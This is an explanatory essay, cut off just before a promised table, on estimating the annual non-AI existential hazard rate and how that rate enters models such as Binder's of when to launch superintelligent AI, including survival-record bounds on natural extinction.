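# Estimates of non-AI existential risk and their use in calculations about delaying AI

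## What a non-AI hazard rate is and why a delay calculation needs one

A non-AI hazard rate is the annual probability that something other than advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroids and supervolcanoes all contribute to it, as do dangers nobody has yet identified. The rate matters to a small body of work on when humanity should build superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Researchers who expect such systems to be dangerous often recommend waiting until people know how to make them safe, but humanity would still face the other dangers during the wait.

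Suppose people could build superintelligent AI either today or ten years from now, and that building it today carries a 20% chance of catastrophe, which ten years of safety research would reduce to 15%. (Both numbers are illustrative.) If nothing else could go wrong in the meantime, waiting would be safer, because it would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 80% to 85%. A non-AI hazard rate of 0.1% a year adds a chance of just under 1% that some other catastrophe happens during the ten years. The chance of avoiding catastrophe both during the wait and at launch is then 84.2%, so waiting is still safer. At 1% a year, the chance of catastrophe during the wait is 9.5%, the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to 76.9%, and building today is safer. The two options are equally safe at about 0.6% a year.

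Even an analyst with firm views about AI risk needs an estimate of non-AI risk to say whether to wait. A full delay model compares every possible launch date instead of two, but it needs the same estimate. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) summarises a 2021 model by Binder in which the best date comes when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background hazard.

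The non-AI hazard counts against waiting only because these models assume that a well-aligned superintelligence, one whose goals match what people want, would remove most of the other dangers. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, makes a strong version of this assumption, that such a system could eliminate every further risk. Bostrom is more guarded, writing that advanced AI could "remove or reduce" many other threats, for example by helping states avoid war and by countering new bioweapons. The strength of the assumption determines how much of the hazard to count against delay. If aligned AI removed only half of it, only that half would count, because the other half would threaten humanity whether or not people waited.

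Bostrom compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. On any given day the disease is unlikely to kill, but the risk adds up, while the operation concentrates a large risk in a few hours and a more skilful surgeon may turn up later. The patient's daily risk corresponds to the non-AI hazard, and Bostrom expects humanity's version of it to grow as powerful technologies other than AI appear. (His own calculations mostly count a different cost of waiting, the ordinary deaths of people alive today.)

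Leaving the non-AI hazard rate out of a delay calculation amounts to setting it at zero. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object to a growing literature that weighs the benefits of new technology against existential risk while assuming that halting technological development carries no risk. Halting is not safe if any risky technology already exists. In a delay model with a zero hazard rate, someone who cares only about survival would accept any further delay for any further gain in AI safety, however small.

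### Which event the rate refers to

Extinction is the death of all humans. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity but not everyone. A collapse is the worldwide loss of industrial civilisation, from which people may or may not recover.

One event can meet some of these definitions but not others. A pandemic that killed half of humanity in two years and brought down power grids, trade and industry everywhere would be a global catastrophe and a collapse, but not extinction, since about four billion people would still be alive. It would be an existential catastrophe only if the survivors' descendants could never rebuild.

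Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), described a very similar case in an interview with Andy Fitch. In this case, a disaster wrecks both civilisation and the environment so badly that people remain foragers permanently. His other example was a "world in chains", in which a totalitarian regime gains global power and enslaves the population. Such a regime might kill comparatively few people, so it could be an existential catastrophe without being a global catastrophe.

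The wording of the broad definition has changed over time. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces it to a 2002 paper by Bostrom, who included any outcome that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life. Ord's shorter version is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Philosophers still dispute what that means. Hilary Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* discusses whether to define the loss in terms of potential or expected value, and what kind of probability an expected value would require. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a narrower definition, extinction or a "similarly complete and permanent loss of welfare", which might well exclude Ord's foragers if their lives were tolerable.

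Forecasters need more precise definitions than these to give numerical estimates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate short-run forecasts) estimated the chances of various disasters. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says the tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. Humanity would therefore count as extinct if only 3,000 people survived, even if they later repopulated the planet. According to the post, the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the world's people, yet neither clearly qualifies as a catastrophe, because the deaths took decades.

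The estimates depend heavily on these definitions. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the chance of extinction at 6%. A delay model needs the chance of an existential catastrophe, which must be at least as high as the chance of extinction, because extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe. The chance of an existential catastrophe is probably well below that of a global catastrophe, since humanity could recover from many events that kill a tenth of the population. But it could be higher, because a world in chains could be an existential catastrophe without killing that many people.

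### State risk and transition risk

State risk is risk that accumulates for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of asteroids. If nobody can deflect them, one of a given size is more likely to strike by 2030 than by 2029. The risk of nuclear war accumulates in the same way.

Transition risk comes once, when people take a dangerous step such as building a new technology. Bostrom, who seems to have originated the distinction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), calls it step risk. The length of the step does not generally determine how dangerous it is. McAleese treats the arrival of superintelligence as a transition risk. Total risk spikes and then stops rising, either because the catastrophe has happened or because the AI now prevents other catastrophes. The basic delay calculation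 therefore weighs the reduction in transition risk from AI against the additional state risk that accumulates from everything else during the delay.

Some non-AI risks are not state risks, however. McAleese warns that a delay could also expose humanity to future technologies, such as advanced synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology, each of which may bring its own spike in risk. A ten-year delay adds the danger of one of these spikes only if the technology arrives within those ten years, before an aligned AI exists to help people through it. Including such technologies in a single yearly rate hides the importance of the order of arrival, because it spreads a few spikes with unknown dates evenly over time.

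The 2024 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* considers the timing of risky experiments in technology generally. If each experiment carries a fixed danger whenever people run it, running them all earlier doesn't change the chance of catastrophe. Postponing them all doesn't change it either, unless people use the time to make the experiments safer or end up never running some of them. A delay model differs because it postpones only AI, while other risky steps go ahead on their own schedule.

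### From a probability to a yearly rate

Forecasters usually give a probability over a long period, such as a century. Delay models use a hazard rate, which is the probability per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. The rate is conditional because existential catastrophe can happen only once.

Let *h* be the hazard rate and let *S* be the probability that the catastrophe has not happened after *T* years. In each short stretch of time, the world loses a fraction of whatever survival probability it still has, and that fraction is *h* times the length of the stretch. Written as an equation, d*S*/d*T* = −*hS*, with *S* = 1 at the start. If *h* stays constant, the solution is *S* = exp(−*hT*), an exponential decline. The probability *P* that the catastrophe happens within *T* years is whatever survival leaves over:

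*P* = 1 − exp(−*hT*)

Solving for *h* turns a forecast into a rate:

*h* = −ln(1 − *P*) / *T*

A 1 in 6 chance of catastrophe over a century corresponds to a constant hazard rate of −ln(5/6)/100, or 0.182% a year. Dividing 1/6 by 100 gives 0.167%, which is too low. A catastrophe can happen in a given year only if none has happened before, so the annual rate must be slightly higher than a hundredth of the total.

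An annual hazard rate can also be converted into a risk per century. A hazard of 0.1% a year gives a risk of 1 − exp(−0.1), or 9.5%, over a century, slightly less than the 10% found by multiplying the annual rate by 100. The error from multiplying grows at higher rates. At 1% a year, multiplying gives 100%, but the correct figure is 63%.

Simple division introduces little error when the probability is small. The logarithm expands as −ln(1 − *P*) = *P* + *P*²/2 + *P*³/3 + …, and simple division keeps only the first term. It therefore understates the rate by a fraction of about *P*/2, which is half a percent of the rate when *P* is 1%.

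| Probability over a century | Simple division, per year | Exact rate, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.01000% | 0.01005% |
| 10% | 0.100% | 0.105% |
| 1 in 6 | 0.167% | 0.182% |
| 50% | 0.500% | 0.693% |

Using the wrong number of years can do more damage than skipping the logarithm. The tournament's forecasters stopped updating their answers on 31 October 2022, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, so their forecasts for 2100 cover about 78 years. The median expert's 6% chance of extinction becomes 0.079% a year over 78 years. Someone who treated it as a forecast for a full century would get 0.062%, about a fifth too low. Simple division over the correct 78 years gives 0.077%, a much smaller error. (The 6% includes extinction caused by AI, so even the correct rate is not yet a non-AI hazard.)

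Hazard rates from separate causes can be added together, but adding their probabilities slightly overstates the total risk. If nuclear war and engineered pandemics each carried a 5% chance of existential catastrophe over a century, and neither affected the other, each would have a hazard rate of 0.0513% a year. Their combined rate would be 0.1026% a year, which converts to a 9.75% chance per century, slightly less than the 10% from adding the probabilities. An analyst can therefore build a non-AI hazard rate one cause at a time, or subtract the rate for AI from a total.

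### The assumption of a constant rate

Both formulas assume that the hazard rate is constant over the period, but the definition allows it to vary. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let it depend on the state of technology, which may bring both new pathogens and better vaccines. They write the probability of survival as exp(−∫*h*(*t*) d*t*), integrating over all the years so far. If the rate is constant, the integral is *hT* and this reduces to the simpler formula.

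When the rate does vary, −ln(1 − *P*)/*T* still gives the correct average over the period, but the hazard during a delay may differ from that average. Suppose again that the chance of catastrophe over the next hundred years is 1 in 6, and that the hazard is 0.05% a year for the first fifty years and about 0.315% a year for the rest. The average is still 0.182% a year, but a ten-year delay starting now would expose humanity to a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, while the constant-rate formula gives 1.8%. If the higher rate came first, the formula would underestimate the risk.

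Humanity also has almost no chance of surviving for very long periods under a constant hazard rate. At 0.1% a year, the chance of catastrophe passes 63% after a thousand years and 99% after five thousand. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that long-run survival is possible only if the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero, fast enough for its sum over all future years to be finite. A constant rate may be a fair approximation for a delay of a decade or two, but it is much less reliable in a model that recommends waiting for a century.

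Rates taken from long-range forecasts also need care because they may not describe a world that has held AI back, which is the world a delay model has to represent. A forecaster thinking about 2100 may expect superintelligent AI to arrive well before then and to increase or reduce the other dangers.

The constant-rate assumption fits natural hazards such as asteroids fairly well, because their frequency changes little from one century to the next. But it fits Ord's odds for the next hundred years poorly, because he expects new risks to arise faster as humanity's power grows.

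## Binder's timing model and the assumed rate of 0.1% a year

Damon Binder's 2021 model compares building superintelligent AI now with waiting, using an equation simple enough to solve by hand. Its two inputs are the non-AI hazard rate, which Binder set at 0.1% a year, and the speed at which research makes AI safer. The 0.1% figure also appears in a British report on the economics of climate change and in online arguments about pausing AI, but it does not always measure the same thing.

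Binder assumes that people can build a superintelligent AI whenever they choose. If it is aligned, humanity achieves its full potential and the other dangers end, but otherwise humanity goes extinct. The only aim is to maximise the chance of the good outcome, so it makes no difference whether that outcome arrives in 2030 or 2130, or how many people die of old age in the meantime. Binder also treats all good futures as equally good. He leaves out futures worse than extinction, though he thinks he could include them by making the model more complicated.

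The model assumes that every attempt succeeds. Allowing for harmless failures would not change whether an attempt was worth making, because people would be back where they started, but allowing for costly failures would. Binder points out that the same problem arises outside AI. Some biological research might raise the risk from pandemics for a few years but then lower it permanently, and a geoengineering project might end the danger from climate change or cause a catastrophe of its own.

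### When to stop waiting

Let *d* be the non-AI hazard rate. Let *S* be the probability that humanity survives *t* years without superintelligent AI, and *p* the probability that an AI launched after *t* years is aligned. Survival falls at the hazard rate, so *S*′ = −*dS*, where the prime means the rate of change per year. The chance that everything goes well is the chance of surviving until the launch multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds:

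*W* = *Sp*

Differentiating gives *W*′ = *S*′*p* + *Sp*′, and substituting for *S*′ gives

*W*′ = *S*(*p*′ − *dp*)

Since *S* is always positive, waiting helps as long as *p*′ is greater than *dp* and hurts once it is smaller. At the best launch date the two are equal, which means that

*p*′/*p* = *d*

People should therefore keep waiting until the proportional yearly gain in AI safety has fallen to the non-AI hazard rate.

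Binder multiplies the annual hazard *d* by *p*, the chance that an AI launched now would be aligned. A nuclear war that ended humanity during the wait would prevent the launch, but the launch might have failed anyway. If *p* is 50%, a hazard of 0.1% a year lowers the chance of success by 0.05 percentage points for each year of waiting. Since *p* can't exceed 1, this loss can't exceed *d*. As Binder notes, it is therefore always right to wait while safety is improving by more than *d* a year, which at his hazard rate is 0.1 percentage points.

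The condition can also mislead because it covers only the next moment. Suppose AI risk stays at 20% for twenty years and then a breakthrough cuts it to 5%. Safety isn't improving today, so the condition favours launching now, with an 80% chance of success. Waiting for the breakthrough gives a 93% chance, after subtracting the hazard of those twenty years. Binder mentions the problem in a footnote.

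One of his results needs no assumption about how safety research goes. If the hazard rate never falls below some minimum, humanity should launch eventually, however dangerous the AI, because waiting forever means certain extinction. The minimum also limits the wait. Launching at the best date must be at least as good as launching today, and even a perfectly safe AI is useless if humanity dies first. So if *p*₀ is the chance of success today and *d* is the minimum hazard, exp(−*dt*) must be at least *p*₀, which gives

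*t* ≤ −ln(*p*₀)/*d*

With a hazard of 0.1% a year, the longest justifiable wait is 105 years if an AI built today has a 90% chance of being aligned, and 693 years if it has a 50% chance. These are upper limits, and the best date is usually much earlier. The argument fails if the hazard rate can fall towards zero without help from AI.

### The risk at which to launch

To get a number, Binder assumes that the hazard rate is constant and that the risk from AI falls exponentially. Write *r* for the probability that a launch causes extinction, so that *p* = 1 − *r*, and let *r* shrink at a rate *k*, so that *r* = *r*₀ exp(−*kt*). Then *p*′ = *kr*, and the condition for the best date becomes

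*kr* = *d*(1 − *r*)

Solving for *r* gives the risk at which people should stop waiting:

*r*\* = *d*/(*k* + *d*)

Binder assumes a hazard rate of 0.1% a year and a 10% annual decline in AI risk. The stopping risk is then 0.001/0.101, or 0.99%. (If a 10% decline means that each year's risk is exactly nine-tenths of the last, *k* is 0.105 and the stopping risk is 0.94%.) On these assumptions, humanity should launch once the chance of an AI catastrophe falls to about 1%, rather than wait for it to fall much further.

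The formula no longer contains the starting risk *r*₀. Someone who puts the risk from AI built today at 50% should therefore accept the same 1% risk at launch as someone who puts it at 10%, but should wait about 39 years rather than 23 to reach it. The table applies the model to a starting risk of 20%.

| Years of waiting | AI risk at launch | Chance that another catastrophe comes first | Overall chance of success |
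|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 7.4% | 1.0% | 91.7% |
| 20 | 2.7% | 2.0% | 95.4% |
| 30 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 96.1% |
| 40 | 0.4% | 3.9% | 95.7% |
| 60 | 0.05% | 5.8% | 94.1% |
| 100 | 0.001% | 9.5% | 90.5% |

The best launch date is just after thirty years, but the overall chance of success changes little around that date. Launching ten years earlier or later lowers that chance by less than one percentage point, while launching immediately lowers it by sixteen.

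The stopping risk *r*\* depends on the ratio of the hazard rate *d* to the rate *k* at which AI risk falls, since *r*\*/(1 − *r*\*) = *d*/*k*. An error in *k* therefore matters as much as an error in *d*. If AI risk fell by 2% a year instead of 10%, the stopping risk would be 4.8% at the same hazard rate. Binder writes that he was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble. His own inputs give only 1%, and a stopping risk of a few per cent would require slower safety research or a higher hazard rate.

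Under the exponential curve, the early years of waiting also reduce the risk most. From a starting risk of 20%, the first year removes 1.9 percentage points and the thirtieth removes 0.1. People who argue about pausing AI disagree about whether real delays would work like this, since a short pause might achieve very little and a longer one much more. They also disagree about how fast the risk would fall. In a 2025 exchange on the discussion site LessWrong, one commenter thought a well-timed pause of five years or less could halve the risk. Halving it in five years corresponds to a *k* of about 14% a year. Another commenter, discussing a 4% risk from AI, doubted that a one-year pause would reduce it meaningfully, arguing that good safety research depends on deploying the technology and learning from its use.

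Under Binder's condition, with a 4% AI risk and a 0.1% hazard, a one-year pause breaks even if it lowers the AI risk to about 3.9%. To justify launching without the pause, a sceptic has to believe that a year of extra work would lower the risk by less than about 0.1 percentage points. This is possible if a pause cuts off the experience researchers learn from, but it is a much stronger claim than that pauses are inefficient.

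### Why a selfish actor would launch sooner

So far *d* has meant the chance that something other than AI destroys humanity. Binder observes that most actors care more about their own survival, or that of their descendants or ideals. Such an actor faces a higher hazard than humanity does, because it includes everything that would destroy humanity and anything that would destroy only the actor. His example is a government that fears nuclear attack. If it put its own risk of destruction at 1% a year (an illustrative figure), the formula would give it a stopping risk of 0.01/0.11, or 9.1%. It would be willing to launch at about nine times the risk that is best for humanity.

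Binder argues that publishing a safety technique may increase existential risk, because it can lead the government to launch its AI earlier. Suppose the AI would carry a 12% risk, and researchers publish a technique that lowers it to 8%. The government now launches, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk reached 1%. Binder calls this a risk compensation effect.

The effect of publication depends on what would have happened without it. If the government's own researchers were cutting the risk by 10% a year, the government would have reached its 9.1% threshold within three years anyway, and publication would make the launch earlier and slightly safer. Publication does harm if secrecy would have delayed the government long enough for a more patient developer to get the risk down to 1% first. Binder's static comparison of the two thresholds doesn't show which case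 is more likely.

The most extreme selfish actor is a single person, whose yearly risk of death comes mostly from ordinary causes. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* builds a different kind of delay model around people in that position.

### Where the 0.1% comes from

Binder introduces the rate of 0.1% a year with "let us assume", to get a feel for the result, and cites no source for it. He also warns that any quantitative estimate of the acceptable AI risk is very speculative. The rate is an example, so it isn't evidence of how dangerous nuclear weapons or pathogens are.

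The British government's report on climate change, the *Stern Review* (2006), used the same rate earlier. Economists who compare present costs with future benefits apply a discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit counts for less with each year of waiting. One reason to discount is that there may be nobody left to enjoy the benefit. According to Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the review allowed for this by assuming a 0.1% chance each year that humanity dies out, which he converts to 9.5% over a century.

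Bostrom gives the rate in a footnote to his claim that people who have examined the question fairly typically estimate total existential risk this century at 10–20%. He adds that these estimates rely heavily on subjective judgement and that the most reasonable figure could be much higher or lower. Besides the *Stern Review*, the footnote mentions an informal poll that he and Anders Sandberg reported in 2008. Its respondents, mainly academic experts on global catastrophic risks, gave a median 19% chance that humanity would go extinct before 2100, or about 0.23% a year. Bostrom cautions that they may not represent the wider expert community.

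The *Stern Review*'s rate therefore looks like a slightly cautious version of the usual opinion, but that alone doesn't justify using it in a delay model. Bostrom's range covers every cause, including machine intelligence, which he lists among the significant risks of the coming decades, so part of it is the AI risk that a delay model has to count separately. The range also covers permanent ruin short of extinction, while the *Stern Review*'s rate covers only extinction. And Bostrom reports the *Stern Review*'s rate as an input to a discounting calculation, without deriving it from particular dangers.

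Discounting also doesn't require a very accurate estimate of the extinction rate. If extinction were the only reason to discount, a benefit a century away would count for 90.5% of its face value at 0.1% a year and for 99% at 0.01%. An economist weighing the costs of climate policy could accept that difference. In Binder's model, the same change cuts the stopping risk from about 1% to about 0.1%. A rate that is good enough for climate economics may therefore be off by a factor of ten, which would give a badly wrong answer about when to launch an AI.

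Binder doesn't mention the *Stern Review*, and there is no sign that he took his figure from it. One in a thousand is a round number that people choose when they want something small but not negligible, so its use by several writers doesn't make it better supported.

### The same figure in arguments about pausing

On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter used 0.1% a year to test a ten-year delay, supposing that AI built now would carry a 10% existential risk. Ten years of background risk adds about one percentage point, so delay makes sense if it can bring AI risk below 9%. Binder's formula gives almost the same threshold. The chance of success after ten years is exp(−0.01) × (1 − *r*), where *r* is the AI risk after the delay. This exceeds the 90% available today if *r* is below 9.1%. The thresholds differ slightly because of the factor *p*, since some of the futures lost to other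 catastrophes would have been lost to AI anyway.

This test is easy to pass if safety research goes roughly as well as Binder assumes. At his rate of 10% a year, a 10% risk would fall to 3.7% in a decade. Passing the test shows only that a ten-year delay is better than none, not that ten years is the best length.

The same commenter expected the risks of nuclear war and pandemics to rise in the years before superintelligence and then probably be solved, which fits badly with a constant rate of 0.1% a year. If people pause AI when it is already advanced enough to make other dangers worse, the hazard during the pause could be well above today's, and the threshold for justifying the wait would then be higher than 9.1%.

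Other participants start from lower numbers. In another forum discussion, a commenter also supposed a rate, in this case 1% per century, or about 0.01% a year, for the current hazard, and guessed that most of it comes from existing nuclear stockpiles and climate instability. On that view, most of the century's risk comes from technologies that do not exist yet.

### A price for speed

In the 2025 LessWrong exchange, the commenter who thought a pause could halve AI risk also put the trade-off at "something like 0.1% existential risk per year of delay". This figure is the largest increase in existential risk that the commenter would accept to get advanced AI a year sooner, which is a different quantity from Binder's similar-sounding hazard rate.

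The hazard rate is a fact about the world, however hard it is to estimate, but the loss from delaying AI also depends on what a person values. For someone who cares only about survival, as Binder assumes, each year of delay lowers the chance of survival by *dp*, where *d* is the annual hazard rate and *p* is the chance of alignment. A 0.1% hazard and a 90% chance of alignment give a loss of 0.09 percentage points a year. The loss is greater for anyone who also wants the medical and economic benefits of AI sooner.

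In the commenter's own breakdown, little of the 0.1% came from those benefits. Counting only the people who die during a year's delay, the commenter would accept a risk of just 0.002%. The other 0.098 percentage points came from outside dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. About 0.7% of the world's population dies each year, so someone who regarded extinction as no worse than eight billion ordinary deaths, and expected AI to prevent all such deaths, would accept a 0.7% risk to save a year. Accepting only 0.002% means treating an existential catastrophe as about 350 times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive.

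Another participant thought 0.1% was very aggressive, arguing that no government would knowingly take a 0.1% risk of extinction to get AI a year earlier and that society would probably endorse a level closer to 0.01%. The first commenter agreed that governments would refuse if they faced the choice openly, but replied that they already seem to tolerate large catastrophic risks from nuclear weapons that they could reduce with some sacrifice. People may also judge the choice differently depending on which option is the status quo, so that speeding up AI and adding 0.1% of risk feels worse than declining to slow it down to avoid the same risk.

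A third position in the exchange put the common-sense price nearer to 1%. Societies spend vastly more on healthcare than on preventing existential catastrophe, which suggests that they care most about people alive today. The first commenter tried the same method and got 0.1% again. American death rates for people in their thirties are about 0.25% a year, and halving that to allow for people's preference for their children's lives gives roughly 0.1%. The calculation contains nothing about war, pathogens or asteroids. Its result matches Binder's assumed hazard by accident. (The commenter had little sympathy for the method anyway.)

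Economists usually value risk in money. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million at which American policymakers value a life. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. By the same calculation, avoiding a 0.1% risk is worth $10,000 and avoiding a 0.01% risk is worth $1,000. One commenter therefore values an extra year of advanced AI at $10,000 per person by this measure, and the other at $1,000.

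The value of a life inferred from people's behaviour can be several times lower than official values. Jones estimates that the United States effectively spent about 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a Covid-19 mortality risk of about 0.3%. At $10 million a life, spending more than 30% of GDP would have been justified if it had removed the whole risk.

Mistaking the extinction risk people would accept to avoid a year of delay for an annual risk can lead to errors in the other direction too. In another LessWrong thread, a commenter criticized the view that people should slow AI only if each year of delay cuts extinction risk by more than 1 percentage point. The commenter wrote that anyone who followed this policy consistently would be accepting a 1% chance of death every year and would more likely than not cause extinction within a century. A 1% annual risk does compound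 to 63% over a hundred years, but the argument works only if people face the same choice every year. Another participant replied that AI is close to being the only trade of this kind, so once people have made it there are no further gambles to add up.

### Political disruption during a delay

The commenter who named 0.1% was also picturing a political situation in which at least the United States is already taking strong action against the risk of misaligned AI and has accepted many years of delay. A war, a pandemic or some other outside shock could disrupt this, and people might then build powerful AI under worse governance. The commenter guessed that such shocks had about a 1% chance of happening each year, and that any one of them had a substantial chance of greatly increasing the risk from AI. The participant who had proposed 0.01% accepted that 0.1% made sense on this reading.

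That 1% is ten times Binder's hazard rate, but a shock of this kind need not kill anyone. It damages the future by making a later launch more dangerous. Suppose that shocks arrive at a rate *q* and that each one pushes people into launching immediately, with a chance of success lower by an amount *D*. Binder's condition for waiting then becomes

*p*′ > *dp* + *qD*

If shocks occur at a rate of 1% a year and each raises AI risk by 10 percentage points, the extra term is 0.1 points a year, about as much as a 0.1% annual hazard of extinction. With Binder's other inputs unchanged, the stopping risk rises from 1% to 2%. Someone who mistook the 1% shock rate for an extinction hazard and substituted it for *d* would get a stopping risk of 9.1% and launch far too soon.

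*D* is as uncertain as the rate of the shocks, and its sign can change. A frightening war or pandemic might make governments more careful with AI, in which case the chance of disruption would be a reason to wait longer. The 1% also applies only where careful governance already exists. Where companies are racing and governments have done little, a shock would do less damage to governance, which weakens the commenter's case for accepting 0.1% of risk a year to go faster.

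## Natural extinction risk estimated from humanity's survival record

Binder assumed his hazard rate of 0.1% a year, but researchers can estimate the natural part of the non-AI hazard from evidence. *Homo sapiens* has survived asteroids, volcanic eruptions and other natural hazards for at least 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used that record to estimate how high the natural extinction rate could be. They preferred this to adding up the risks from separate hazards, because any list may omit dangers that nobody has identified, while the survival record covers those too.

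### Which rates the record makes improbable

Suppose natural causes have a constant annual probability *m* of ending humanity. The chance of surviving *T* years is then exp(−*mT*). Since *T* is known and *m* is not, we can use this formula to calculate how probable it is that humanity would have lasted this long under each possible value of *m*. Statisticians call this probability the likelihood of *m*.

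A rate of 1 in 100 million a year would have given humanity a 99.8% chance of surviving 200,000 years, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use it as their baseline. To find the rate at which survival would have had only some small probability *L*, set exp(−*mT*) equal to *L* and solve:

*m* = −ln(*L*)/*T*

If *L* is one in ten, *m* is 2.303/200,000, or about 1 in 87,000 a year. If *L* is one in a million, *m* is 13.816/200,000, or about 1 in 14,500, which the paper rounds to 1 in 14,000.

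| Annual extinction rate | Chance of surviving 200,000 years | Chance of extinction per century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 10⁻⁸⁷ | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 485 million | 1.0% |
| 1 in 14,500 | 1 in a million | 0.69% |
| 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.11% |
| 1 in 870,000 | 8 in 10 | 0.011% |

An annual extinction rate of 1 in 87,000 is unlikely but quite possible, since at that rate one species in ten would survive as long as humanity has. At 1 in 14,500, only one in a million would. Binder's 0.1% a year cannot be the natural extinction rate unless natural dangers have become far worse recently.

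The calculation still works if some of its assumptions are wrong. If the extinction rate varied, the same bounds apply to its average over the whole period. If technology, a larger population and a wider geographic range have made modern people harder to wipe out than their ancestors, the rate is lower today than it was in the past, and the upper bound still holds.

### Longer lineages and other mammals

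A longer survival record gives a tighter bound. A Moroccan fossil of an early modern human is about 315,000 years old, which lowers the two bounds to 1 in 137,000 and 1 in 23,000 a year. Counting from the split with the Neanderthals, about 588,000 years ago, gives roughly 1 in 255,000 and 1 in 43,000. Counting from the emergence of the genus *Homo* two million years ago gives 1 in 870,000 (about 1 in 8,700 per century) and about 1 in 140,000.

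The bound from the whole genus is less secure than the others, because a genus can survive while most of its species die out. Several species of *Homo* died out during those two million years, so the survival of the genus is weaker evidence about the risk to any single species.

Extinction rates for other mammals offer a rough check on these bounds. The highest fossil-based estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or 1 in 560,000 a year for a single species. Another estimate, for mammals of the past 66 million years, is 0.4 per million species-years. Both are far below the bounds from 200,000 years of survival, although the higher one is slightly above the 1 in 870,000 bound from the genus. The median hominin species lasted about 970,000 years, after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. If lifespans follow the exponential curve,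 that corresponds to an extinction rate of ln(2)/970,000, or about 1 in 1.4 million a year. Modern humans may be safer because they are numerous and widespread and eat almost anything.

### The objection that survivors always find a record of survival

Anyone who examines humanity's record will find that humanity survived, however dangerous the past was, because an extinct species has nobody left to study it. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) made this point with a toy model of catastrophes that humans might not survive, and concluded that people tend to underestimate the true risk. This objection to estimating risk from survival has most force if a species needs a very long time to develop science. If it needs 200,000 years, every scientist will find at least 200,000 years of survival behind them.

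Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could matter. They recalculated the likelihood on the condition that a species survives until it can investigate its own past, a stage they call observerhood. In their simplest version, observerhood arrives by chance at a constant annual rate. If that rate is high, the original likelihood is nearly unchanged. As it falls towards zero, the likelihood approaches

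(1 + *mT*) exp(−*mT*)

Setting this to one in ten gives a bound of about 1 in 51,000 a year, compared with 1 in 87,000 without the bias. Setting it to one in a million gives 1 in 12,000, compared with 1 in 14,500. The bias loosens both bounds by less than a factor of two, even if observers would normally take billions of years to appear.

The effect is limited because, where extinction is frequent, the few species that become observers do so quickly. Suppose a species typically dies out after 1,000 years and would normally need a million years to develop science. The rare species that developed science before dying out would take about 1,000 years on average, so their scientists would find a short past. Humanity's long past is therefore still evidence against a high extinction rate.

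The bias becomes severe only if early observers are practically impossible. If observers take exactly *τ* years to appear, the likelihood becomes exp(−*m*(*T* − *τ*)). When *τ* equals *T*, this is 1 for every extinction rate, and the survival record provides no information about the rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a rigid timetable implausible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is about 1 in 485 million (the paper gives 1 in 200 million), and they think it overconfident to give the early arrival of science a lower probability than that. They also point out that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This shows that the timing of cultural change varied, but it is weak evidence about how early people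 could have learned to date fossils.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no correction was needed in the first place. The adjusted likelihood takes it for granted that humanity survived long enough to become observers. But that survival is itself evidence, because it would have been improbable at a high extinction rate. The full evidence is that humanity has lasted *T* years and became observers during that time, which has probability

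*F*(*T*) exp(−*mT*)

where *F*(*T*) is the chance that a species surviving for *T* years has become observers by then. Since *F*(*T*) doesn't depend on *m*, it makes no difference when comparing one extinction rate with another. The original bounds return, even if observerhood takes a fixed 200,000 years.

Thomas supports this by imagining a Martian who studies the Earth and whose existence never depended on human survival. The Martian could take humanity's survival record at face value, and a human who knows the same facts has no reason to interpret it differently. This seems right, although Thomas acknowledges that it is controversial how people should treat their own existence as evidence.

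Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, argues that survival bias hides some of the danger, and that correcting for it shortens the estimate of Earth's habitable future by a factor of ten to a hundred in most plausible cases but still leaves at least millions of years. That implies a natural hazard of no more than about one in a million a year, which hardly matters for a delay of a few decades. Turchin worries more that small human actions could set off an overdue natural catastrophe, which the survival record can't rule out.

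### Asteroids, eruptions and exploding stars

Direct estimates of particular hazards come from craters, volcanic deposits and astronomy. The table converts the average intervals between events, collected by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, into chances per century. Each figure is the chance that the event happens, which may be much higher than the chance that it kills everyone.

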